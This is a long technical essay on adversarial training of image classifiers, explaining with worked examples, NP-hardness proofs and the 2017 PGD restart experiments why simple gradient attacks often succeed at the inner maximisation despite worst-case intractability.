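# Why gradient methods often solve the inner maximisation of adversarial training, although it is non-concave

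## The inner maximisation problem and the gradient methods used on it

Adversarial training trains neural networks to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs, which most networks trained in the ordinary way do not resist. In an example from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a network correctly labels a photograph of a pig, but labels it an airliner once someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. For every training input, the trainer looks for the permitted change that does the most damage, then trains the network on the changed input.

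That search is the inner maximisation, and an attacker has to do the same search to fool a trained network. The loss can have many separate peaks, and finding the highest is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Yet Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a simple method, following the gradient of the loss uphill, does well on real networks. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe adversarial training as the de facto approach to robustness, and practitioners still run it on approximate answers to the inner problem. Researchers have only partly explained why those answers are so often good enough.

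### The objective

A classifier takes an input x, such as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ, to compute a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. Image classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. This loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the data small.

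That aim does not cover inputs that lie near the data but are not part of it. To include them, Mądry and colleagues specify a perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the attacker may make. The most common choice lets each coordinate change by at most ε. Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ norm of a vector is the size of its largest coordinate. The inputs the attacker can reach then form a box of side 2ε centred on the original input, and an adversarial example is an input in this box that the network misclassifies. The box is a convention, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concedes that no such norm models human perception perfectly but defends the choice because it makes the attacker's power explicit.

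The objective of adversarial training is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximisation holds θ fixed and varies δ, for one input at a time. The outer minimisation varies θ, and aims to make the worst-case losses small on average.

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. The trainer draws a batch of inputs, searches for a perturbation δ that raises the loss on each one under the current parameters, and takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed inputs. The process then repeats with the updated parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies the training step when the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximiser, but neither condition holds exactly for the networks considered here.

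The search has to be fast because training repeats it for every input on every pass through the data. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in neural networks, had already tried training on them, but each example required a slow constrained optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, judged that impractical and looked for a faster method.

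### Peaks and gradients

A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Its typical shape is a dome. Every local maximum of a concave function (a point whose loss no small permitted move can raise) is also a global maximum, a point with the highest loss in the whole set. Any method that keeps going uphill will therefore end up at the top, or as near to it as its steps allow. A non-concave function may have several peaks of different heights, and a method that goes uphill stops at whichever one it reaches, which may not be the highest.

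Much of the classical theory of min-max problems assumes that the inner function is concave. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026), which uses adversarial training as an example, calls the inner maximisation "inherently challenging" when it is not.

The inner problem is not concave for neural networks. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is linear within each of many small regions of input space and bends at the borders between them. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a function of this kind may have local maxima, local minima and saddle points, which are flat points from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others.

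Practitioners search this landscape with first-order methods, which use only the values and gradients of the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each input coordinate, and backpropagation, which ordinary training also uses, computes it efficiently. It describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so a first-order method cannot detect a higher peak elsewhere in the box, and it has no direction to move in where the gradient is zero.

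### One step and many steps

The cheapest of these methods is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as if it were linear. Write g for the gradient at x. Close to x, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(x) + g·δ. Over the box this expression is easy to maximise, because each coordinate contributes its own term: set δ to +ε wherever the slope is positive and to −ε wherever it is negative. The gain is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The attack is one line:

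$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

FGSM moves in one step to a corner of the box (or to an edge, if some slopes are zero), using the slopes at the centre. If the loss curves along the way, the corner may be a poor choice. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues strongly advise against relying on FGSM in their 2018 lecture notes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes afresh at each one:

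$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. It does this by clipping each coordinate to its permitted range, which takes time proportional to the number of coordinates. The method is called descent, although it maximises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. A run usually begins at a random point in the box, not at the original input. A restart is another run from a new random point, and the attacker keeps the highest loss reached in any run.

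Mądry and colleagues used few gradient steps. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they set ε to 0.3 and took 40 steps of size 0.01. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 between the two edges of the box. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, they trained with ε = 8 and 7 steps of size 2.

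### An easy case

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) outputs +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input is x = (1, 1), with true label +1, and ε = 0.3. The margin m is the true label times w·x, here 2 − 1 = 1, and the classifier is right when m is positive. The cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), rises as m falls, so the worst change to x is the one that lowers m most.

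That change takes 0.3 from the first coordinate and adds 0.3 to the second. The new input is (0.7, 1.3), with a margin of 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1. The attack lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The loss rises from about 0.31 to 0.64, and no permitted change raises it further. Since the margin is still positive, this box contains no adversarial example, but it would contain one if ε were greater than 1/3.

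FGSM finds the worst corner in one step, while PGD may take several. Suppose PGD has a step size of 0.2 and starts at the random point δ = (0.1, −0.2), which raises the margin to 1.4. The gradient of the loss points along (−2, 1), so each step subtracts 0.2 from the first coordinate and adds 0.2 to the second. After one step δ is (−0.1, 0) and the margin is 0.8. After two steps δ is (−0.3, 0.2) and the margin is 0.2. The third step would lead to (−0.5, 0.4), outside the box, so the projection clips it to (−0.3, 0.3), the worst corner. Every later step is clipped back to this corner, and a restart from anywhere else in the box also ends there.

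Even here the loss is convex in δ, not concave, so the guarantee for concave functions does not apply. The search still succeeds because the uphill direction is the same everywhere in the box, which shows that non-concavity alone does not make a problem hard.

Small changes to real images can do so much damage because every weight adds to the ℓ1 norm, so their effect grows with the number of coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, and FGSM is the exact solution for this kind of model. Feng and Paudice use the same fact to replace the inner maximisation in the linear case with a formula that subtracts ε times the ℓ1 norm of w from every margin.

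### A hard case

Two ReLU units are enough to break this. Let the input have a single coordinate, let the permitted changes d run from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

$$L(d) = \max(0,\, d - 0.2) + 4\max(0,\, -d - 0.5)$$

To the right of 0.2 the loss climbs with slope 1 and reaches 0.8 at d = 1. To the left of −0.5 it climbs four times as steeply and reaches 2.0 at d = −1. In between lies a flat stretch where the loss is zero and so is the gradient. The global maximum is 2.0, and 0.8 is a local maximum that no small move can improve. (By the letter of the definition the interior points of the flat stretch are local maxima too, with value zero.)

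FGSM fails here because the unperturbed input, d = 0, lies on the flat stretch. The gradient there is zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack returns the input unchanged. PGD started from the same point also stays there, which is one reason for starting at random. The result then depends on the starting point. A run from 0.4 goes right, and with steps of 0.25 it passes 0.65 and 0.9 before the projection stops it at 1, with a loss of 0.8. A run from −0.6 goes left and reaches a loss of 2.0 in two steps. The fourfold difference in slope does not affect which way a run goes, because each step uses only the gradient at the current point.

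If the starting points are uniform over the interval, the probability of starting on each stretch is its length divided by the total length of 2. The right-hand slope has length 0.8, so 40% of runs end at 0.8. The left-hand slope has length 0.5, so 25% end at 2.0, the global maximum. The remaining 35% start on the flat stretch and never move. A single run misses the global maximum with probability 0.75, and ten restarts all miss it with probability 0.75^10, about 5.6%. With sixteen restarts, this probability falls to about 1%.

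In nearly all of those failures, at least one of the ten runs reaches 0.8 and none goes higher, so the attacker has a plausible maximum and no evidence of a higher one. Restarts also help less when fewer starting points lead to the higher peak. If the left-hand slope took up a thousandth of the interval, ten restarts would miss it 99% of the time.

### Four meanings of "solved"

The claim that PGD solves the inner maximisation can mean that it reaches the highest loss in the perturbation set, that it comes close to the highest loss, that it finds a misclassification whenever one exists, or that it finds perturbations good enough to train on. Researchers switch between these meanings fairly freely. Zhao, for instance, defines robust risk in one place as the probability that some permitted change causes a misclassification, and in another as the average of the highest loss. An attack can do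 well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

A run on the two-ReLU example that ends at a loss of 0.8 has reached only 40% of the highest loss. Whether it has found a misclassification depends on the loss above which the network errs. If that threshold is 0.5, the run has still produced an adversarial example. If it is 1, adversarial examples exist on the left and the run has missed them all.

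A run can also get close to the maximum and still miss the adversarial examples. One that stops early, at d = −0.95, reaches a loss of 1.8, which is 90% of the maximum, but it finds no adversarial example if the network errs only when the loss is above 1.9. If the threshold is 2.5 instead, the box contains no adversarial examples, and even a run that never leaves the flat stretch leads to the right conclusion, by luck. This is why Zhao insists that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

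Missing the global maximum matters less in training, at least in this example. Suppose that the two slopes, 1 and 4, are the parameters, and that each training step on this input lowers them by 0.1 times the gradient of the loss at the point the search returns. An exact search always returns d = −1, so each step lowers the steep slope by 0.05. After 48 steps, the left-hand peak has fallen from 2.0 to 0.8, the same height as the right-hand one. PGD with one random start per step reaches the left-hand peak only a quarter of the time, so it needs about 192 steps to lower that peak as far, and it also lowers the right-hand peak along the way. The worst-case loss therefore still falls, at a quarter of the speed, even though three quarters of the searches miss the global maximum.

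Mądry and colleagues reasoned similarly when they used a single start per input during training, since the next pass through the data would supply a new one. The toy case is easier for the method than a real network, though, because its two slopes are separate parameters, so lowering one peak never raises the other. In a real network, the same parameters shape the loss throughout the box.

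## What the hardness theorems prove

The claim that the inner maximisation is NP-hard comes from theorems about decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Deciding whether a box contains an adversarial example is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed example by running the network on it and looking at the label. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

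To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a known NP-hard problem into it, which is called a reduction. The usual starting point is 3SAT. Each clause of a 3SAT formula joins three terms with "or", and each term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

### Verifying a network

The later theorems build on *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). *Reluplex* claims that, given a ReLU network and a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether some input satisfies the whole list is NP-complete. Adversarial examples fit this form because the inequalities on the input can describe the box, and those on the output can require a wrong label to score higher than the right one.

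The proof gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network uses a ReLU unit to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds.

This works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, but they can also take any value in between. Katz and colleagues therefore add units that compute max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η) for a small number η, and require the result to lie between 0 and η. They intended this to keep x close to 0 or 1, but x = 1/2 also passes because both terms are zero there. If every input is 1/2, each variable and its negation equal 1/2, so every clause adds up to 1.5 and the network accepts any formula, satisfiable or not.

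Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this half of the proof is flawed and that the other half, which is meant to show that the problem is in NP, has a gap. Katz and colleagues use a suitable input as the quickly checkable proof, but they don't show that one with a short enough description always exists. Sälzer and Lange repair both halves, so the theorem holds.

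Their repair also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLU units are on and which are off (returning zero). They use a list of these states in place of an input. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a fast algorithm can find a suitable input or show that there is none. With k ReLU units there are at most 2^k lists to try, so if k stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange prove that without such a limit, the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value.

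### From a formula to an attack

The attacker's problem is narrower than one with arbitrary inequalities, because its only conditions are that the new input lies in the box and that its label differs from the original one. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that this problem is still NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. The proof assumes that all inputs take the same number of bits and that any two different inputs are at least some distance μ apart, as with digital images.

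Their reduction is easiest to follow on a small formula with three variables and two clauses:

$$(a \lor b \lor \neg c)\;\land\;(\neg a \lor \neg b \lor c)$$

The first clause fails only when a and b are false and c is true, and the second only when a and b are true and c is false. The other six assignments satisfy the formula.

The network has one input coordinate per variable. The unperturbed input is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and ε is 1/2, so the box is the cube in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that coordinates are multiples of 0.01, which makes μ equal to 0.01. The network first rounds each coordinate, so that anything above 1/2 counts as true and anything else as false. Two ReLU units do this, with t standing for the coordinate minus 1/2:

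$$\mathrm{step}_0(t) = \frac{\max(0,\,t) - \max(0,\,t-\mu)}{\mu}$$

The result is 0 when t is zero or negative, and 1 when t is at least μ. It rises steeply in between, but no permitted input falls on this ramp, because the first permitted value above 0.50 is 0.51. The proof therefore doesn't have to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1, since 0.51 and 0.8 count as true just as 1 does.

The rest of the network computes the formula. "Not q" is 1 − q. A second step function, step₁(t), is 1 when t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so "q and r" is step₁(q + r − 2) and "q or r" is step₁(q + r − 1). (Marro and Lombardi print the formula for "or" without the −1, which would make it always true.) For example, the point (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) counts as true, false, true. The first clause holds because a is true and the second because b is false, so the formula equals 1. The point (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) counts as false, false,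 true, so the first clause fails and the formula equals 0.

The network gives label 1 to every point where the formula is 1, except the exact centre of the cube, and label 0 to everything else. The exception matters for this formula because the centre counts as "all false", which satisfies both clauses. Without the exception, the unperturbed input would have label 1, and moving to a point that represents a satisfying assignment would not change the label. With it, the centre has label 0. The point (0.49, 0.5, 0.5), one grid step away, counts as the same assignment but has label 1, so it is an adversarial example.

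An adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, because any satisfying assignment corresponds to a corner of the cube with label 1, and any point with label 1 rounds to a satisfying assignment. Since every formula can be translated quickly, a fast attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would also solve 3SAT quickly. Marro and Lombardi extend the proof to other norms and to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

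PGD would not help on such a network. Unless some coordinate of the random starting point lies within 0.01 of 1/2, the gradient is zero and PGD never moves, so the attack amounts to guessing an assignment. A random guess satisfies this formula three times out of four, but it would satisfy a formula with fifty variables and one satisfying assignment only about once in 10^15 tries.

### Approximate answers

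The same construction shows that the highest loss is hard to compute or even approximate. The two labels have scores of 0 and 1, so the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e), about 1.31, at an adversarial example and ln(1 + 1/e), about 0.31, everywhere else. An algorithm that always found a point with at least a third of the highest loss would therefore find an adversarial example whenever one existed. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes the two losses to about 10 and 0.00005. Larger multiples increase the ratio without limit, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest loss on every network.

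A defender may instead want to know the distance r₀ to the nearest adversarial example. A verifier reports a radius r within which it guarantees that none exists, and its approximation ratio is r₀/r. For distances in the ℓ1 norm, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long 3SAT takes, they also rule out some algorithms that are slower than polynomial.

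The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection that together contain every element. Each set has an input coordinate that starts at 0, and the set counts as chosen once its coordinate exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. The network's output becomes positive only when the chosen sets contain every element. Choosing a set adds about 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the change to the input, so the size of the smallest adversarial change is roughly the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that this number is hard to approximate.

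The argument does not apply to the ℓ∞ box, because raising every coordinate by a given amount produces a perturbation with the same ℓ∞ norm as raising only one. The distance to the nearest adversarial example therefore no longer depends on the size of the smallest set cover.

### Attack and defence

Adversarial training places the attack inside a second search, for parameters that resist it. Marro and Lombardi prove that this makes the worst case harder still. Their problem takes a single input, a radius ε, a network with adjustable parameters θ, and a quick test of which parameter settings are valid. The question is whether there is a valid setting for which every point in the box has the same label as the original input. (The printed theorem says "implies" where the proof needs "and". Read literally, any invalid setting would be a solution.)

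A hardness theorem shows that robust training is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there a θ such that, for every x′, ...?". Complexity theorists conjecture that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ would remain hard even for a computer that could answer any question in NP in one step. If so, even a perfect inner maximiser would not make robust training easy in the worst case.

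The reduction resembles the one for attacks, except that some variables of the formula become parameters. Suppose a is a parameter in the formula above, while b and c remain input coordinates. A setting of a is robust if no values of b and c satisfy the formula. Giving b the opposite value to a always satisfies both clauses, so no robust setting exists.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps to explain why attackers keep breaking new defences, because an attacker needs only one point while the defender has to rule out all of them. They add that formulas with "there is" followed by "for every" are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem depends heavily on the validity test. If all the weights could be set freely, the network could give every input the same label, which would make it robust at any single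 input.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) closes this loophole for a simpler kind of classifier, which labels an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial in its n coordinates. The paper constructs a training set of about n² points on which only classifiers close to a chosen polynomial can be robust. Learning a robust classifier is still hard, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

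The attacker can also face the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that runs an exact attack on every input the trained model receives, and rejects the input if a point within ε has a different label. If an attacker moves a correctly labelled x to a misclassified x′ at most ε away, the defence rejects x′ because x is within ε of it. An attacker with a larger budget has to find a misclassified point whose whole ε-neighbourhood has the same wrong label. That problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

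### From "NP-hard" to "intractable in practice"

These theorems make PGD's success seem surprising only if we also accept several other premises. The argument that attacks on real networks should be intractable runs as follows.

1. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. This is a theorem.
2. P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved this, but few researchers doubt it.
3. An algorithm that is slower than polynomial is too slow for the networks in use. This may be true, but it does not follow from the theorems, which describe how running time grows over an endless family of networks and set no minimum for any particular one.
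4. The search has to succeed on every input. A person who certifies that a network is safe does need this. An attacker can move on to another input, and a trainer can tolerate some misses.
5. The networks that people train resemble the ones in the reductions.

The supposed resemblance between the networks in the proofs and those trained in practice is the weakest of these. Marro and Lombardi say that they choose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings, as is normal in such proofs. Nobody training an image classifier aims for anything like the network built from the two-clause formula, which has weights of 100, flat scores almost everywhere and a special exception for one point.

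3SAT itself can be much easier in typical cases than in the worst ones. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers, programs that look for satisfying assignments, on large formulas that come from checking circuits and software. Katz and colleagues make the same comparison for their verifier, Reluplex. For a network with 300 ReLU units, trying every on-off list would mean checking 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex still proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, because it could ignore many of the units during the search.

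The comparison with SAT solvers has limits. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex can take a few hours to verify such a network at a single data point, so real networks are not easy for exact methods. SAT solvers also backtrack when a choice leads to a contradiction, while PGD only follows the gradient uphill. The success of SAT solvers shows that NP-completeness is compatible with practical success, but it does not explain why a method as simple as PGD would succeed.

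Marro and Lombardi answer the objection that their networks are artificial by arguing that trained networks can learn functions as complex as Boolean formulas, so they may also contain the structure that makes 3SAT hard. Networks certainly have the capacity for this, and Sälzer and Lange's result for a single hidden layer suggests that even modest ones do. But this shows only that some parameter settings are hard to attack, not that training on photographs or digits leads to them. Marro and Lombardi's own measurements suggest that it often does not, since a pool of ordinary attacks came close to the exact answers on small networks. Their argument is stronger when someone deliberately chooses a network that hides its adversarial examples, as in cryptographic constructions.

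### Classifiers with fast attacks

For some restricted classifiers, researchers have proved that attacking is easy, or nearly so. Linear classifiers, which FGSM attacks exactly, are the simplest case.

Quadratic classifiers are already harder. Awasthi and colleagues note that checking exactly whether one is robust at a given point is NP-hard, but they have a fast algorithm for a looser version of the problem. With high probability, it either finds an adversarial example within a distance of Cδ√(log n), where C is a constant, or proves that there is none within δ. (Marro and Lombardi's summary leaves out the wider radius.) If the nearest adversarial example lies between the two distances, either outcome is possible. For an image with 784 pixels, √(log n) is about 2.6, so the two distances differ by a factor of about 2.6C.

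The algorithm replaces each coordinate with a vector, which makes the problem quick to solve. The maximum of this relaxed problem is at least as high as the true one, so if it is too low to change the label, no adversarial example exists within δ. Otherwise the algorithm uses random directions to turn the vectors back into ordinary coordinates, and keeps the best of several attempts. Some coordinates may overshoot δ, which is why the radius has to grow. Awasthi and colleagues think a much smaller factor is unlikely, because it would require a better approximation than any known for a well-studied optimisation problem.

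Other easy cases depend on the data. Marro and Lombardi cite work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who found exact polynomial-time attacks on classifiers trained on product distributions, in which each coordinate is independent of the others. Photographs do not fit this assumption, because their neighbouring pixels are correlated.

Image classifiers trained with PGD belong to none of these easy classes, but they do not look like the networks in the reductions either. A theorem about average-case hardness, the difficulty for a typical network and input rather than the worst one, would be more informative about them. Marro and Lombardi (2023) left average-case hardness as an open question. A proof would need assumptions about the training data, and they consider such proofs very difficult to obtain except in special cases.

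## The 2017 experiments: many local maxima with similar losses

Researchers had written down the min-max objective of adversarial training by 2015, but they did not expect to solve its inner maximisation. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, judged it difficult in general. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, called it "intractable in general" and added that a full search at every training step would be impractical anyway.

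Both groups therefore used a linear approximation around the original input. Shaham and colleagues approximated the loss, while Huang and colleagues approximated the probability that the network gives to the true label. In the ℓ∞ box, both approximations lead to the single FGSM step.

FGSM takes only one gradient step and can miss many adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham's group obtained 70% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7. At that ε, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since this changes no pixel by more than 0.5, and the network can give the grey image only one label. With ten equally common labels, robust accuracy would be at most 10%, so FGSM must have missed adversarial examples for at least 60% of the images.

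### Restarts from 100,000 points

Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD on the full problem, attacking both ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images from the MNIST and CIFAR10 test sets. For each image they started 20 runs from uniformly random points in the box and recorded the loss throughout. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. The 20 loss curves also stayed close together, especially on CIFAR10.

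To look for rarer outcomes, they chose five images from each data set and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, though they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the normally trained ones. In the two-ReLU example, by contrast, the final losses would have split into three groups.

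Similar losses would be unsurprising if every run reached the same maximum, as happens with a linear classifier. To check this, the team measured the distances and angles between all pairs of maxima. The distances were close to the expected distance between two random points in the box. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so at ε = 0.3 that distance is about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 784} \approx 6.9$$

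while opposite corners of the box are 16.8 apart. (Both figures ignore the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.) The angles were close to 90 degrees, which is also typical of random directions in a space with hundreds of coordinates. Runs from different starting points therefore ended at perturbations with almost nothing in common.

Two PGD runs can end far apart without reaching different local maxima. If a pixel has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero and PGD leaves it at its random starting value, so the two end points could differ only in such pixels. The loss would then be constant along the straight line between them, but Mądry and colleagues found that it was highest at the two ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. Even in the middle, it was considerably higher than at a random point in the box, so the maxima seem to lie in a shared region of high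 loss, at least along these lines.

The experiments also showed why a linear approximation at the original image describes the loss poorly across the whole box. Some adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at that image, so the linear approximation predicts that the loss falls where it actually rises. The perturbations also aligned less well with the gradient as they grew. On the larger CIFAR10 network with ordinary training, FGSM reduced accuracy to 32.7%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 3.5%.

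Mądry and colleagues compare this landscape with that of ordinary training, which a folk explanation says works because the loss has many local minima in parameter space with nearly equal values. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't explain why the local maxima in input space have similar values.

### The universal first-order adversary

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly better local maxima than PGD. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and expected a network that resists it to resist all other first-order attacks.

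This follows only if the clustering holds beyond the images they examined. Five images per data set is a small sample. If they were picked at random, and 45% of all images had outliers that 100,000 restarts would reveal, the chance that none of the five had any would still be 0.55^5, or about 5%. The 20-run plots cover some more images, but 20 runs can only reveal outliers that are fairly common.

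The conjecture also requires that other first-order methods do no better than PGD from random starting points. Restarts cannot test this because they change only the starting point, not the loss function, step size or update rule. The team tried other attacks on its adversarially trained networks, and none did better than PGD. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's loss function left 94.0% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy. Perturbations made on other networks and transferred to this one left at least 95.4%. On CIFAR10, PGD reduced accuracy to 45.8%, the Carlini-Wagner loss to 46.8% and transferred perturbations to 64.2%.

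The team used PGD to optimise the Carlini-Wagner loss as well, and made nearly all of the transferred perturbations with PGD or FGSM. They therefore varied the loss and the source network much more than the search method, so the results gave little reason to rule out a better first-order search.

The conjecture is also about losses, while robustness depends on predicted labels. Even if the conjecture is true, PGD may miss an adversarial example at a slightly higher maximum.

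Finally, the argument assumes that first-order attacks are the ones that matter. Mądry and colleagues argue that they are, since nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods. They compare this restriction to the assumption in cryptography that attackers can only run polynomial-time algorithms. The cryptographic assumption is safer because it covers every fast algorithm, whatever information the algorithm uses. Restricting attackers to gradients leaves out fast attacks that try many perturbations and look only at the network's output. The team expected attackers without access to the gradients to be weaker, which is reasonable when the gradients help find perturbations with high loss.

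### How much 100,000 restarts can miss

Mądry and colleagues concede that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". They say only that such maxima are hard to find with first-order methods.

The basin of a maximum is the set of starting points from which PGD ends there. If the basin fills a fraction p of the box, then n independent random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% for n = 100,000 gives

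$$(1-p)^{100{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{100{,}000} = 0.003\%$$

If no run finds a higher maximum, then with 95% confidence the basins of all higher maxima together fill at most about 0.003% of the box around that image.

In high dimensions, a region that fills only 0.003% of the box can be almost as wide as the box. A cube half as wide as the box along every coordinate fills half of it in one dimension and a quarter in two, but in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image it fills only 2^−784, or about 10^−236. A basin of this shape and size could exist around every test image, and no feasible number of random restarts would find it. To fill 0.003% of the box, a cube would have to be 98.7% as wide as the box along every coordinate, or 99.7% on CIFAR10, where an image has 3,072 coordinates.

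Real basins need not be cubes, and many pixels may not affect which maximum PGD reaches. Suppose that PGD reaches the higher maximum whenever k particular pixels start in the correct half of their range, whatever the other pixels' starting values. The basin then fills 2^−k of the box. With 15 such pixels, that is about 0.003%, and at least one of 100,000 restarts would probably start in the basin. With 20, there is about a 91% chance that none would.

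A small peak can also have a large basin, as the worst corner does for a linear classifier. The experiment is therefore good evidence against higher peaks whose basins cover much of the box, but it is almost no evidence against higher peaks with small basins.

In an extreme case from the hardness proofs, a network encodes a formula with fifty variables and a single satisfying assignment. If the 100,000 runs were repeated on this network, practically all of them would end at the same low loss and miss the global maximum. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained differ in an important way, because PGD raised their loss from almost any starting point instead of getting stuck where the loss is flat. But the clustering of final losses would not be enough to distinguish the two cases. An exact solver could distinguish them, at least on networks small enough for it to handle.

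### Similar losses and different labels

The accuracy figures for the adversarially trained MNIST network show that small differences between maxima matter. The network classified 98.8% of unperturbed test images correctly. Mądry and colleagues then attacked it with different amounts of computation:

| PGD steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
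| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The attack that used the most computation reduced the network's accuracy on the test images from 98.8% to 89.3%, a drop of 9.5 percentage points. The single 40-step run, which used the least, reduced it by 5.6 points. It therefore missed at least two fifths of the adversarial examples that the longer attack found, even though the landscape experiments suggest that its final losses were typically close to those of other runs.

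The reason, as in the two-ReLU example, is the threshold for misclassification. With cross-entropy and ten labels, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means the true label has more than half the probability, so the network must be right. A loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) means the true label has less than a tenth, so some other label must have more and the network must be wrong. Between these values, whether the network is right depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the other labels.

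Suppose only two labels are plausible for some image, so the loss threshold for misclassification is about 0.69. If PGD runs end at losses between 0.60 and 0.70, a histogram of those losses would look tightly clustered. But if 5% of the runs end above the threshold, a single run has a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example, while 20 restarts find one with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

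On ordinary networks the losses are usually so far above the threshold that the spread makes little difference. Adversarial training lowers the losses, leaving more images close to the threshold. So clustering that is tight enough for attacking an ordinary network can be too loose for measuring the robustness of an adversarially trained one.

### Later attacks on the same networks

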